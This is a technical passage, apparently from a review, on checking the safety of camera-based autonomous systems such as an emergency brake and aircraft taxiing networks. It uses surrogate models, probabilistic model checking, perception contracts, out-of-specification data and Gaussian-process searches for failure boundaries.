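
The model first expands distance and speed into a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features. Three further stages double the resolution until the image measures 32 by 32 pixels. The sun enters only at the end, through an operation that rescales and shifts each channel of the image:

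new value = (1 + γ(z)) · old value + β(z)

Here z is the sun's height, and γ and β are simple learned functions. Both start at zero, so the sun has no effect when training begins. Because the operation acts the same way on every pixel in a channel, the state largely determines where things are, and the sun determines how bright they look. Moving shadows are hard to represent this way because they change only some pixels.

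The training data come from 240 simulated braking runs with 13,056 frames, and the sun stays fixed within each run. Fifty whole runs were kept for testing, so no test frame has a near-duplicate from the same run in the training data. The controller received the true distance during these runs. A controller given inaccurate distances will more often be at short range and high speed, so the data may contain few frames from such situations, although varied starting points (5 to 60 m, 2 to 30 m/s) partly make up for this. Training takes about 30 seconds.

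The table compares the generated images with test frames. Pixel error is the root mean square error in pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

| Images | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Large GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Runway | Small copy by Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
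| Runway | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Runway | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Runway | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Brake, grey | GAN by Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Brake, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Brake, colour | GAN by Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Brake, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

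The runway result is the most convincing, because the small copy had indirectly seen the test pictures in training and still did worse. The colour comparison is less even, because the world model received the sun's true height for every frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The test frames also come from the same set of runs as the world model's training data. Cai and colleagues did not publish their GAN's training data, so it may have been tested on unfamiliar scenes. Even the best colour model has a pixel error of 12% of the range from black to white. Pixel error also doesn't measure whether the network reads the right distance from an image, as the car on the hill showed.

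### The brake, cell by cell

For each of the brake's 10,000 cells, Akinwande and colleagues then simulated 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents, and marked the cell as unsafe if any of them led to a collision. For the remaining cells, the tool calculated bounds on all the states the car could reach, step by step. If the bounds were too loose to rule out a collision, it split the cell into smaller ones or analysed several steps at once. Finally, it worked backwards to find the states from which a collision was still possible, and checked that the car could not reach any of them.

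With the grey GAN that had left 38.7% of the cells undecided, this procedure classified every cell, 6,536 as safe and 3,464 as unsafe. Working backwards settled 3,774 of the safe cells, and analysing several steps at once settled three. The run took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

Given the benchmark's constants, the network's estimates from camera images can decide the outcome in only about 30% of the grid. The car slows by 2.53 m/s every second without braking and by 7.93 m/s with full braking. It hits the obstacle from about 32% of the grid even if it brakes fully from the first frame, and it stops in time from about 38% even if the brake never engages. Since 34.6% of the cells are unsafe, only about 250 cells contain collisions that better perception or control might have prevented, and some of those count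 as unsafe only because one corner is unsafe. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, which is fewer than the roughly 3,800 from which the car would stop without braking.

On the colour version, with the world model as the surrogate, the procedure decided 82% of the cells (4,677 safe and 3,498 unsafe) in 550 hours. Nearly all of the remaining cells had not yet been started, and a full run is expected to take about 3,600 hours. The component also had to be changed, because the original distance network uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, for which current tools give poor bounds. In ten hours the tool proved 120 cells with a simpler network, but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The colour results are for the simpler network, whose distance estimates are off by 0.38 m on average, compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

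The authors measured how closely the images match, but state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The frames they tested against also came from a simulator. They do not claim that the bounds hold despite rounding errors in the underlying software.

### Probabilities instead of images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that also keeps an aircraft on the centre line. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong, so their surrogate needs no images.

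Such a table is called a confusion matrix, and developers usually have one already. The authors sort heading errors into three classes, numbered 0 to 2, with 0 for an aircraft that is on course. They then count how TaxiNet classified 11,108 pictures whose true class they knew. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability:

| True class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
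|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| 1 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

If the aircraft's true heading is in class 2, the surrogate reports this correctly with a probability of 0.516. It reports that the aircraft is on course with a probability of 0.377, and the controller then steers as if that were true. A second table does the same for the distance from the centre line. Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, the tables form a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

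The size of the chain depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, and building it doesn't require looking inside the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues had used the same idea earlier in DeepDECS, a method for designing controllers.

The table contains a zero because TaxiNet never mistook class 1 for class 2 in 2,101 pictures, so the chain gives this mistake a probability of zero. But if the true rate were one in a thousand, about one in eight sets of 2,101 pictures would still contain no example. The paper therefore also calculates confidence intervals for the final probability. It makes two simplifications. It treats errors in heading and position as independent, although a bad picture could easily cause both, and it converts the network's outputs from metres and degrees into classes, which hides small errors that stay within a class.

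### Errors that persist

The chain also draws each step's error independently of the previous one, whereas real errors often have lasting causes, such as low sun or a dirty lens.

Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check that rejects pictures on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. After a rejection, the aircraft takes another picture, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. The check rejects 17.9% of the pictures. If the limit is three, the chain gives a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%, that the aircraft gives up, because it treats rejections as independent. But if glare causes the rejections, the next picture will contain the same glare, and the probability is closer to 17.9%.

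The chain also treats successive estimates as independent, so the probability that the surrogate reports class 2 as class 0 five times in a row is 0.377⁵, or 0.8%. If the cause of the error persists for all five pictures, the probability is nearly 38%. An aircraft that can survive one wrong estimate but not five is therefore in much more danger than the chain predicts. For a system that fails after a single wrong estimate, the chain overstates the danger, because five independent estimates have a 91% probability of including at least one such error.

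*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to build a separate table and a separate Markov chain for each environmental condition. Suppose a network misreads 5% of pictures in clear weather and 70% in glare, and half of all runs take place in glare. A single table would use the average error rate of 37.5% and give a probability of 0.7% for five misreadings in a row, while separate tables would give 8.4%. But engineers have to identify glare as a condition in advance, and a condition that begins halfway through a run needs further modelling.

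Proofs that use image generators do not have this weakness. They also allow the latents to change at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to the zenith between two frames. These unrealistic jumps can cause false alarms but not false-safe errors, because a proof that covers every sequence of sun heights also covers the one in which the sun stands still.

### Deliberately pessimistic probabilities

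Engineers can bring some of this caution into a probabilistic surrogate by replacing each probability with an interval and having the model checker use the worst value in it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* does this for a component that either detects an obstacle or misses it. The method divides the states into bins, for example by distance, and estimates an interval for the probability of detection in each bin. The paper proves that if every interval contains all the true probabilities in its bin, and the model of the rest of the system is also conservative, the calculated probability of safety is no higher than the real one.

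All the intervals have to be right at once, so each one needs a higher confidence level. To be 95% sure that all 100 intervals are right, an engineer has to be 99.95% sure of each. Suppose a bin contains 200 test pictures and the component detects the obstacle in 190 of them. The normal approximation puts the lower end of the interval at 92% for a single bin, but at just under 90% if the bin is one of 100. Finer bins therefore widen the intervals, both because there are more bins and because each contains fewer pictures. Coarse bins allow narrower intervals but average over differences within the bin. If a bin spans 20 m to 30 m, and the component detects 99% of obstacles at 20 m and 80% at 30 m, a narrow interval around the bin's average contains neither value.

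*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses intervals for the error probabilities of the estimated position and adds a check for new surroundings. The check uses data collected there to calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. In a related variant from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible positions instead of one, and the table gives the probability of each set.

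Persistent errors remain a problem even when the intervals are wide. An interval may contain the true probability of a miss in a single picture, but five misses in a row can be far more likely than the fifth power of the interval's upper bound.

### A simple function with an allowed error

The last kind of surrogate consists of a simple function, such as a straight line fitted to the network's estimates, and a region around that function. It needs no probabilities. A verification tool has to show that the system stays safe whichever estimate in the region the surrogate returns at each step. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

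The region can be derived from data, by making it just wide enough to cover the errors the network has made so far. It can also be derived from the requirement, in which case it is called a perception contract. Peper and colleagues describe such contracts as bounds on the accuracy of the estimates that are sufficient to verify the whole loop. To derive one, the engineer starts from the collision to be avoided and calculates how large the network's errors can be without causing it.

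Take the car at 96.84 km/h, which needs about 46 m to stop and travels 1.3 m between frames. Suppose that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is below 55 m. If the network never overestimates by more than 7 m, the estimate drops below 55 m by the time the true distance is 48 m. The next frame comes at 46.7 m at the latest, and the car just stops in time. Every later estimate also stays below 55 m, so the brake stays on. Underestimates cannot cause a collision here, but they can cause needless braking. If a second requirement forbids full braking for obstacles more than 80 m away, the network may underestimate by up to 25 m. The contract is then

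true distance − 25 m ≤ estimate ≤ true distance + 7 m

This region is asymmetric, which a single average error would not show. The average error in light rain, 0.56 m, is well inside the region. The error in heavier rain is almost 11 m, and an overestimate of that size would fall outside it.

If the network always stays within the region, a proof about the surrogate also holds for the network, so false-safe errors cannot occur. Persistent errors don't invalidate the proof either, because it already allows for the worst estimate at every step. The drawback is false alarms, because the region contains sequences of estimates that the network would never produce, such as alternating between 25 m too short and 7 m too long. If the region is built from data, including a single test picture with a huge error among thousands may make it too wide for any proof to succeed.

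Engineers also cannot confirm the condition "always", because they cannot check the network on every possible image. If an engineer tests 1,000 images and every estimate falls inside the region, the true rate of estimates outside it could still be about 0.3% per image. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about a third of 140-frame braking runs would have at least one estimate outside the region. One such estimate need not cause a collision, but the proof would no longer cover that run. Păsăreanu and colleagues make a similar objection to some earlier abstractions of this kind, whose probabilistic guarantees about the perception model do not translate into a probability that the whole system is safe.

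## Using data from inside and outside the specification

An allowed-error region built from test results can only be as wide as the errors in those results. If all the results come from light rain, the region will not allow for the much larger errors in heavier rain. Image generators and probability tables have the same weakness when their data contain no heavy rain.

In-spec data show whether a surrogate reproduces the component's normal behaviour, including its ordinary errors, while out-of-spec data show whether it reproduces how the component fails when the weather is worse than specified or the camera breaks. Engineers need out-of-spec data because the car can leave the specified conditions. Rain can exceed the specified limit of 20, for example, and whoever designs a fallback for heavier rain needs to know whether the estimates get worse gradually or all at once.

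### Categories of input

Choosing data requires finer categories than "inside" and "outside" the specification. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes such categories for a standard that two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, were drafting. Its example is a network used during take-off, whose specification has two parameters, speed and altitude. Speed ranges from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound), and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

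Inputs in the interior of this range are nominal. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has two or more. (The paper defines a corner case as having "at least one", but all its examples have two.) Some corner cases cannot occur. For example, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would mean an aircraft standing on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists. Kaakai and colleagues call this an infeasible corner case and count it among the outliers, their term for all inputs outside the range.

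Inputs in two further categories fall within the specified range but are not nominal. An inlier is an input that a processing error has moved into the range, for instance when a lost zero turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. A novelty falls within the range only because the specification lacks a parameter. In the example, the missing parameter is air temperature, so in unusually warm air the network can give a response that would be correct at a different speed.

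The same categories apply to the emergency brake. Suppose again that the maker promises the brake will work at speeds up to 100 km/h and rain settings up to 20, and now also at air temperatures from −20 to 40 °C.

| Category | Example for the brake | Use in checking a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 70 km/h, rain 10, 15 °C | Ordinary errors of the distance network |
| Edge case | 100 km/h, rain 10, 15 °C | Longest stopping distance within the promise |
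| Feasible corner case | 100 km/h, rain 20, 15 °C | Combined effect of speed and rain |
| Infeasible corner case | 70 km/h, rain 20, −20 °C | None, since the rain would fall as snow |
| Outlier | 70 km/h, rain 30, 15 °C | Growth of the error beyond the promise |
| Inlier | The car drives at 130 km/h, but the speed arrives in miles per hour, as 81 | Late braking caused by a wrong but plausible input |
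| Novelty | 70 km/h, rain 10, 15 °C, low sun shining into the lens | Errors with a cause that the specification omits |

Novelties are especially hard to handle for a surrogate with few inputs. More data will not help it tell low sun from an overcast sky, so the engineer has to add the sun as an input. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect novelties in operation, because if developers had known how to detect a feature, they would already have made it a parameter. They therefore rely on a careful search for missing parameters during development. They suggest guarding against inliers by comparing the input with one from a different kind of sensor, which for the brake could be a second speed measurement.

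They also require developers to keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the network's training data, because the network is not meant to process them. The surrogate's data, however, should include these inputs and the component's outputs for them, because the surrogate is meant to reproduce whatever the component does.

An input's category depends on which part of the system the engineer is looking at. In the take-off example, there is too little training data from airports below sea level, so the network only has to work from sea level upwards. The unit around it, which includes the code that prepares its inputs, still has to handle the lower airports. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is therefore an outlier for the network but a corner case for the unit. Similarly, a carmaker could promise that the brake will respond safely up to a rain setting of 40, using the network to estimate distances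 at settings up to 20 and a simple fallback above that. Images taken at settings between 20 and 40 would then be out-of-spec for the network but in-spec for the brake.

The operating boundary can also move. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if nobody considered them when setting that limit, the developers have to extend the range to Mach 0.5 later. A surrogate with no data beyond Mach 0.4 would have to be rebuilt.

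### Why in-spec data alone mislead

Suppose an engineer fits a surrogate that predicts the network's distance estimate from the true distance and the rain setting, using only rain settings up to 20. If rain makes little difference in that range, the surrogate's output will hardly depend on it, and at a setting of 60 it will still predict an error of about half a metre. A simulated car that relies on the surrogate then stops in time, even though it may crash when using the real network. This is a false-safe error, and no test on in-spec data would reveal it.

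Using a neural network as the surrogate does not make extrapolation reliable. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network consists of a finite number of linear pieces, so along any straight path away from the data it eventually follows a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that trained networks often become nearly linear soon after leaving the range of their training data. If the distance network's error rises by 0.1 m between rain settings of 18 and 20, a linear continuation adds another 2 m by a setting of 60. The real error might instead jump to 11 m at a setting of 25 and then level off.

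Surrogates that output a class, such as "detected" or "missed", can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that multiplying an input to a ReLU classifier by a large enough number almost always brings the classifier's confidence in some class close to 100%. This happens because the class scores eventually become linear in the multiplier and grow at different rates, so the gap between them grows without limit. However, the proof concerns inputs arbitrarily far away, and a rain setting cannot exceed 100. The proof therefore gives a reason to distrust high confidence outside the data, but no estimate of the error just beyond the operating boundary.

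A surrogate's own uncertainty estimate may not show where its errors are large. In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) tested Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty with every prediction, as surrogates for slow simulations of aircraft designs. The reported uncertainty was no higher for the designs with the largest errors than for the rest, and its median was slightly lower. All these designs came from the same sampling plan as the training data. Far outside the training data, Gaussian processes of this type report high uncertainty, so they may still be useful for spotting inputs plainly out of range.

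### Where out-of-spec inputs come from

The easiest way to get data from outside the specification is to widen the simulator's parameter ranges. A simulator that renders rain at a setting of 20 can also render it at 60, and it supplies the true distance for every image. But simulated heavy rain may lack important effects of real heavy rain. In the brake's simulator, it leaves tyre grip unchanged, so the car stops sooner in a downpour than a real one would. Widening every range independently also creates combinations that hardly ever occur. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) mentions a coverage measure that can propose sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, and advises filtering such proposals by how likely they are in real life. The reversed supply voltages in the inverter's grid are a similar waste of effort.

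Engineers can also inject sensor faults by blacking out the image, deleting rows of pixels or repeating an old frame. Suppose the camera freezes for half a second at 96.84 km/h, before the car has started to brake. By the end of the freeze, the car has travelled about 13 m and the distance estimate is too long by the same amount, a larger error than in the heavy-rain run. The network's estimate is still correct for the frozen frame. A surrogate that computes the estimate from the current true distance cannot reproduce this fault unless it also receives earlier distances.

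Injected faults are unrealistic mostly because of their timing. A loose plug fails on rough roads rather than at random moments, and a camera with built-in diagnostics may report the fault before the brake uses the frame. A sensor fault can even be within the specification. Kaakai and colleagues count system health among the parameters of the operating domain, so a specification can require the brake to keep working with a damaged camera.

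Image corruptions are software filters that add noise, blur or fog to pictures. They are easy to apply, and if the true distance in the original picture is known, it also holds for the corrupted one. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for the European aviation regulator EASA, distinguishes changes to pixels, objects, scenes and scenarios. Most filters change only pixels. A rain filter adds streaks but not reflections on the road or spray behind the car ahead. The component may therefore handle the filtered pictures but fail in real rain, or the reverse.

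Recordings of real incidents are the most realistic source, but they are few and include only what someone noticed and reported. The true distance is often unknown because no second sensor measured it. The recordings are also unsuitable for closed-loop tests, because if the current component brakes earlier than the one in the recorded car did, the remaining frames no longer match the car's position. Engineers can still use the recordings to compare the surrogate with the component frame by frame, if they can reconstruct the surrogate's inputs.

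### Outputs without a verdict

An engineer can run the component and the surrogate on any input, inside or outside the specification, and measure the discrepancy between their outputs. However, the specification may not define whether the component's output is acceptable. For example, a black image has no correct distance. Similarly, the maker has promised nothing at a rain setting of 60, so a collision there, however undesirable, violates no stated requirement. Without a requirement, the engineer cannot define the safety margin needed to count false-safe errors.

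An engineer can report discrepancies for out-of-spec inputs, but cannot call them failures until someone writes a requirement for those inputs. Kaakai and colleagues give a general pattern, in which the network must not receive inputs from outside its range, and the system around it must recognise such inputs and can switch to another function. For the brake, the requirement could be that above a rain setting of 20, the system warns the driver within one second and does not release a brake it has already applied. A surrogate of the distance network alone is not enough to check this, because the warning depends on the part that recognises the rain.

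### Separate test sets

A sensible minimum is three held-out test sets: one in-spec, one near the boundary and one out-of-spec. The near-boundary set should cover both the operating boundary and the failure boundary. For the operating boundary, it might contain rain settings from 15 to 25. For the failure boundary, it needs runs that end in a near miss or a light collision, including some in light rain. Random sampling finds few of these runs.

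Results should be reported separately for each set. Suppose the mean absolute discrepancy is 0.1 m on 900 in-spec images, 0.8 m on 50 near-boundary images and 4 m on 50 out-of-spec images. The average over all 1,000 images is 0.33 m, which describes none of the three sets. It also depends on the mix of images, and would be about 2.1 m for the same surrogate with 450 in-spec, 50 near-boundary and 500 out-of-spec images.

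Breaking down the out-of-spec results by cause also helps, since a surrogate may reproduce the effect of heavy rain well but not that of a frozen camera at all. An engineer can get an idea of how the surrogate handles conditions nobody thought of by leaving one cause, such as fog, out of the fitting data and then testing on it.

Sahu and Carlan describe a way to make test sets harder. They pick a measure of data quality, add inputs until the set reaches a target value, and check whether the component's measured performance drops. If it does, the new inputs have exposed a weakness. Performance dropped in both of their case studies, on recognising stop signs and railway tracks. The same procedure could work for a surrogate, where a growing discrepancy from the component would indicate a weakness. But the average error over such a set no longer estimates the error on the road, because the engineer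 selected inputs for being difficult, so that estimate has to come from a random sample with no inputs added.

Testing many models on the same data makes the results less trustworthy, as it does with circuit surrogates. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, accept the practice only if it is carefully controlled.

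### Letting the surrogate abstain

A surrogate can abstain when a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, and the engineer then runs the original component instead.

Ben Braiek and colleagues built such a detector for small neural networks that use 15 design variables, such as wing shape and engine thrust, to predict an aircraft's maximum take-off weight, time to climb and required runway length. They first ran each network on held-out designs and labelled those with unusually large errors, between 1.4% and 5% of the total. They then made many small random changes to each design and recorded how strongly the network's output and its slope reacted. Finally, they trained a classifier to recognise the high-error designs from these reactions. They reasoned that because the original simulation is smooth, a surrogate that reacts strongly to a tiny change is probably wrong at that point.

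On new designs, the detector caught 73% to 93% of the high-error cases, and 70% to 76% of its alarms were correct. Sending the flagged designs to the original simulation lowered the overall error by 12% to 47%.

The original simulation took almost three hours for the test designs, and the networks took less than 0.02 seconds. Adding the detector increased the time to between two and thirteen minutes, which reduced the speed-up from at least several hundred thousand times to between 14 and 94 times. If a share q of the inputs goes to the original simulation, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/q, however fast the surrogate is. For the time to climb, the detector flagged about 7% of the designs, which limits the speed-up to about 14 times.

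For the brake, this slowdown would occur where a surrogate is most useful. If half the inputs in a test are out-of-spec and the detector flags all of them, the test runs at most twice as fast as with the original. An engineer does better to include out-of-spec data when fitting the surrogate and have it abstain only on inputs unlike any of the fitting data.

It is also uncertain how well this detector would work for a camera network. The high-error designs came from within the sampled range, so the experiment did not test inputs from outside it. The smoothness assumption suits a physics simulation, but a distance network's own estimate may jump when a shadow falls across the road. The detector might then flag a surrogate for reproducing the jump correctly.

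In a closed loop, a single flagged frame affects the whole run. If the detector flags 1% of frames independently, about three quarters of all 140-frame runs contain at least one flagged frame. Discarding those runs would waste most of the work and probably make the brake look safer than it is, because unfamiliar inputs tend to be the dangerous ones. The engineer can instead render the flagged frames and run the real network on them, but this requires keeping the full simulator available throughout. This fallback is not available in a proof. Wherever the surrogate abstains, the verification tool has to allow for any possible estimate, so the proof will usually fail if the surrogate can abstain close to the obstacle.

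The car may have its own detector. Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor that keeps the component from processing unfamiliar images. A surrogate for a brake with such a monitor must also reproduce the monitor's decisions, including its mistakes. Otherwise the simulated brake will act on estimates that the real one would have rejected.

### What the guidance requires

Aviation and road-vehicle guidance mostly concerns the component's data, and most of the guidance is not yet binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its AI concept paper in June 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the intended operating domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation evidence covers "normal,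 abnormal and edge-case conditions". The paper does not specify any amounts of data.

It is hard to say how much data is needed because nobody has a good measure of whether a dataset is complete. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative a dataset is. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) argues that EASA makes the operating domain central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on how to define one. That criticism predates the third issue of EASA's concept paper.

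In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA (2024) call for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They also want evidence that a model is robust to disturbed inputs, unexpected inputs and inputs it has not seen in training, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) report that the guidance requires operators to monitor environmental conditions after certification and check that they match the training data. Cima and colleagues call this kind of check a prerequisite for any guarantee about unseen inputs.

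ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera that performs poorly in rain. It requires datasets that approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan object that it gives no practical guidance on collecting them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and defines a separate life cycle for datasets, from requirements through verification to maintenance. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of ISO standard.

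A principle in EASA's conference paper could also apply to surrogates, although the paper does not mention them. If someone fully and independently verifies the outputs of an AI-based tool, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on unverified outputs in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An engineer who uses a surrogate only to find suspected failures, and re-runs each one on the original, would probably fall under the first case. An engineer who uses it to claim that there are no failures relies on unverified outputs, and would have to qualify the surrogate first.

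## Searching for the failure boundary and checking what is found

Runs that end in a near miss or a light collision show where the failure boundary lies, but random sampling finds few of them. Engineers can search for them with another kind of surrogate, a regression model of the safety margin. It predicts only how a whole run ends, skipping the images and distance estimates. For the emergency brake, the inputs might be the starting speed, rain setting and height of the sun. The output is the gap in metres when the car stops, counted as negative after a collision.

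The search runs in a loop:

1. Run the original brake in the simulator on a few inputs spread over the whole range, and record the margins.
2. Fit a model that predicts the margin for any other input and gives an uncertainty with each prediction.
3. Find the untested input whose verdict, "met" or "violated", is least certain.
4. Run the original on that input and refit the model with the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no verdict is in serious doubt or the computing budget runs out.

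Each run of the original requires about 140 rendered images. The model needs only a short calculation per prediction, so the engineer can use it to rate a hundred thousand untested inputs before the next run of the original.

### Predicting the margin with a Gaussian process

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which many engineers call Kriging. It assumes that similar inputs lead to similar results. For each input, it gives a mean as the prediction and a standard deviation as the uncertainty. Both change with each new result. In *Surrogate Models for Testing Analog Designs under Limited Budget*, Bloem, Larrauri and colleagues used a Gaussian process to test an Infineon voltage reference.

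The model starts from an assumed average margin, a typical spread s around that average and a distance ℓ over which similarity fades. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a formula in which the similarity of two inputs is r = exp(−distance / ℓ). If the assumed average is zero, a single run with margin y leads to these predictions for any other input:

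predicted margin = r · y

standard deviation = s · √(1 − r²)

Suppose s is 2 m, ℓ is 10 points on the rain scale, and a run at a rain setting of 10 stops with a margin of 2 m. At a setting of 15, the similarity is 0.61 and the predicted margin is 1.2 m, plus or minus 1.6 m. At a setting of 40, the similarity is 0.05 and the predicted margin is 0.1 m, plus or minus 2 m, which is almost the same as the prediction before any run. With more runs, each prediction is a weighted sum of all the recorded margins. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long.

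### The U rule

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, introduced a widely used rule for choosing the next run. The name stands for active-learning Kriging with Monte Carlo simulation. The method draws a large random sample of candidate inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in use, and calculates for each one

U = |predicted margin| / standard deviation

A small U means that the predicted margin is close to zero, very uncertain, or both. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, U also gives the chance that the predicted verdict is wrong:

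| Predicted margin | U | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m ± 0.1 m | 5 | less than one in a million |
| 0.2 m ± 0.2 m | 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 m ± 1.0 m | 1.5 | 7% |

The second candidate has the smallest U, so the engineer runs the original there next. A rule based only on uncertainty would have picked the third. Suppose the car stops 0.1 m too far forward in that run. The predictions for similar inputs then drop too, some to around zero, and the next runs trace the boundary from there.

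The search stops when every candidate has a U of at least 2. *REAK* (2020), which presents a related method, gives the chance of a wrong verdict at U = 2 as 0.023, which is therefore the upper limit for any single candidate when the search stops. Most candidates lie far from the boundary and have a much larger U, which is why the survey *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) calls the stopping rule extremely conservative and says it leads to unnecessary runs.

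Whether the rule is strict enough depends on how rare failures are. If 500 of 100,000 candidates end up with a U just above 2, about 11 of those 500 could be misclassified. If 1,000 candidates fail, 11 errors hardly change the estimated failure rate, but if only 10 fail, the errors could outnumber the failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, a sample of this size would probably contain no failures. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* therefore replaces the method for drawing candidates and targets failure rates between one in a million and one in a billion.

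Some searches stop once the estimated failure rate settles. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) ends the search when the highest and lowest estimates from the last few rounds are close enough. This saves runs, but the estimate also settles when the search keeps refining one stretch of the boundary and has missed another.

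### A runway detector and a taxiing aircraft

Some components only pass or fail, so there is no margin to predict. A runway detector, for example, either finds the runway in an image or misses it. Moss and colleagues convert each miss into a large positive number and each detection into a large negative one, fit a Gaussian process to these numbers, and map its predictions to the range from 0 to 1. The predicted failure boundary lies where the result is 0.5.

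They applied this to a neural network meant for landing an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator drew each image from two inputs, the angle of approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The method also requires an estimate of how common each combination is, so they assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees and that detection matters most at short range.

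Each round of their search tests three inputs:

- the input where the model is most uncertain
- an input on the predicted failure boundary
- a random input from the region where the model predicts failures, with common inputs more likely to come up

The first two rules select mostly common inputs at first and gradually include more rare ones. After 333 rounds, the detector had missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. The estimated failure rate under the assumed flying conditions was 0.58%, so 999 random images would have contained about six failures. The estimate had settled after just over 400 images.

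Moss and colleagues calculated the 0.58% by evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and weighting each predicted failure by how common the input is. Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so they checked the method on three artificial problems with known answers, one of which they had modelled on the shape of the detector's failure region. On that problem, when they chose the 999 inputs in advance, by a grid, at random or by two other standard plans, the surrogate classified more than 99% of all inputs correctly, but the estimated failure rates were off by 26% to 58%. Of these four plans, the grid produced the most accurate surrogate and the worst estimate. Overall accuracy can be misleading because it counts every part of the input range equally, whereas the failure rate depends on the small part that is common in use. With the three search rules, the surrogate classified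 99.98% of inputs correctly and the estimate was off by 0.7%.

SYSAI, a NASA tool, searches for failure boundaries in a closed loop. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues connected it to a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a wing camera and a neural network. The margin depends on the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line during a run of 1,500 images. SYSAI uses many regression trees instead of a single Gaussian process. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and fits a simple model in each, and the trees together provide an uncertainty estimate. A selection rule concentrates the runs near the failure boundary.

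He and colleagues first varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, and then camera faults. When they varied brightness and contrast, the failure boundary was curved, so separate limits for each would not describe it well. In another experiment, they placed a small black square on the image to imitate an insect or dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but it greatly degraded the steering when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

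The paper also reports how often the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centre line at different times of day. The success rate was high from about 9 a.m., when the training images were taken, until 1 p.m. It then dropped sharply because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway.

### Searching for failures of learned agents

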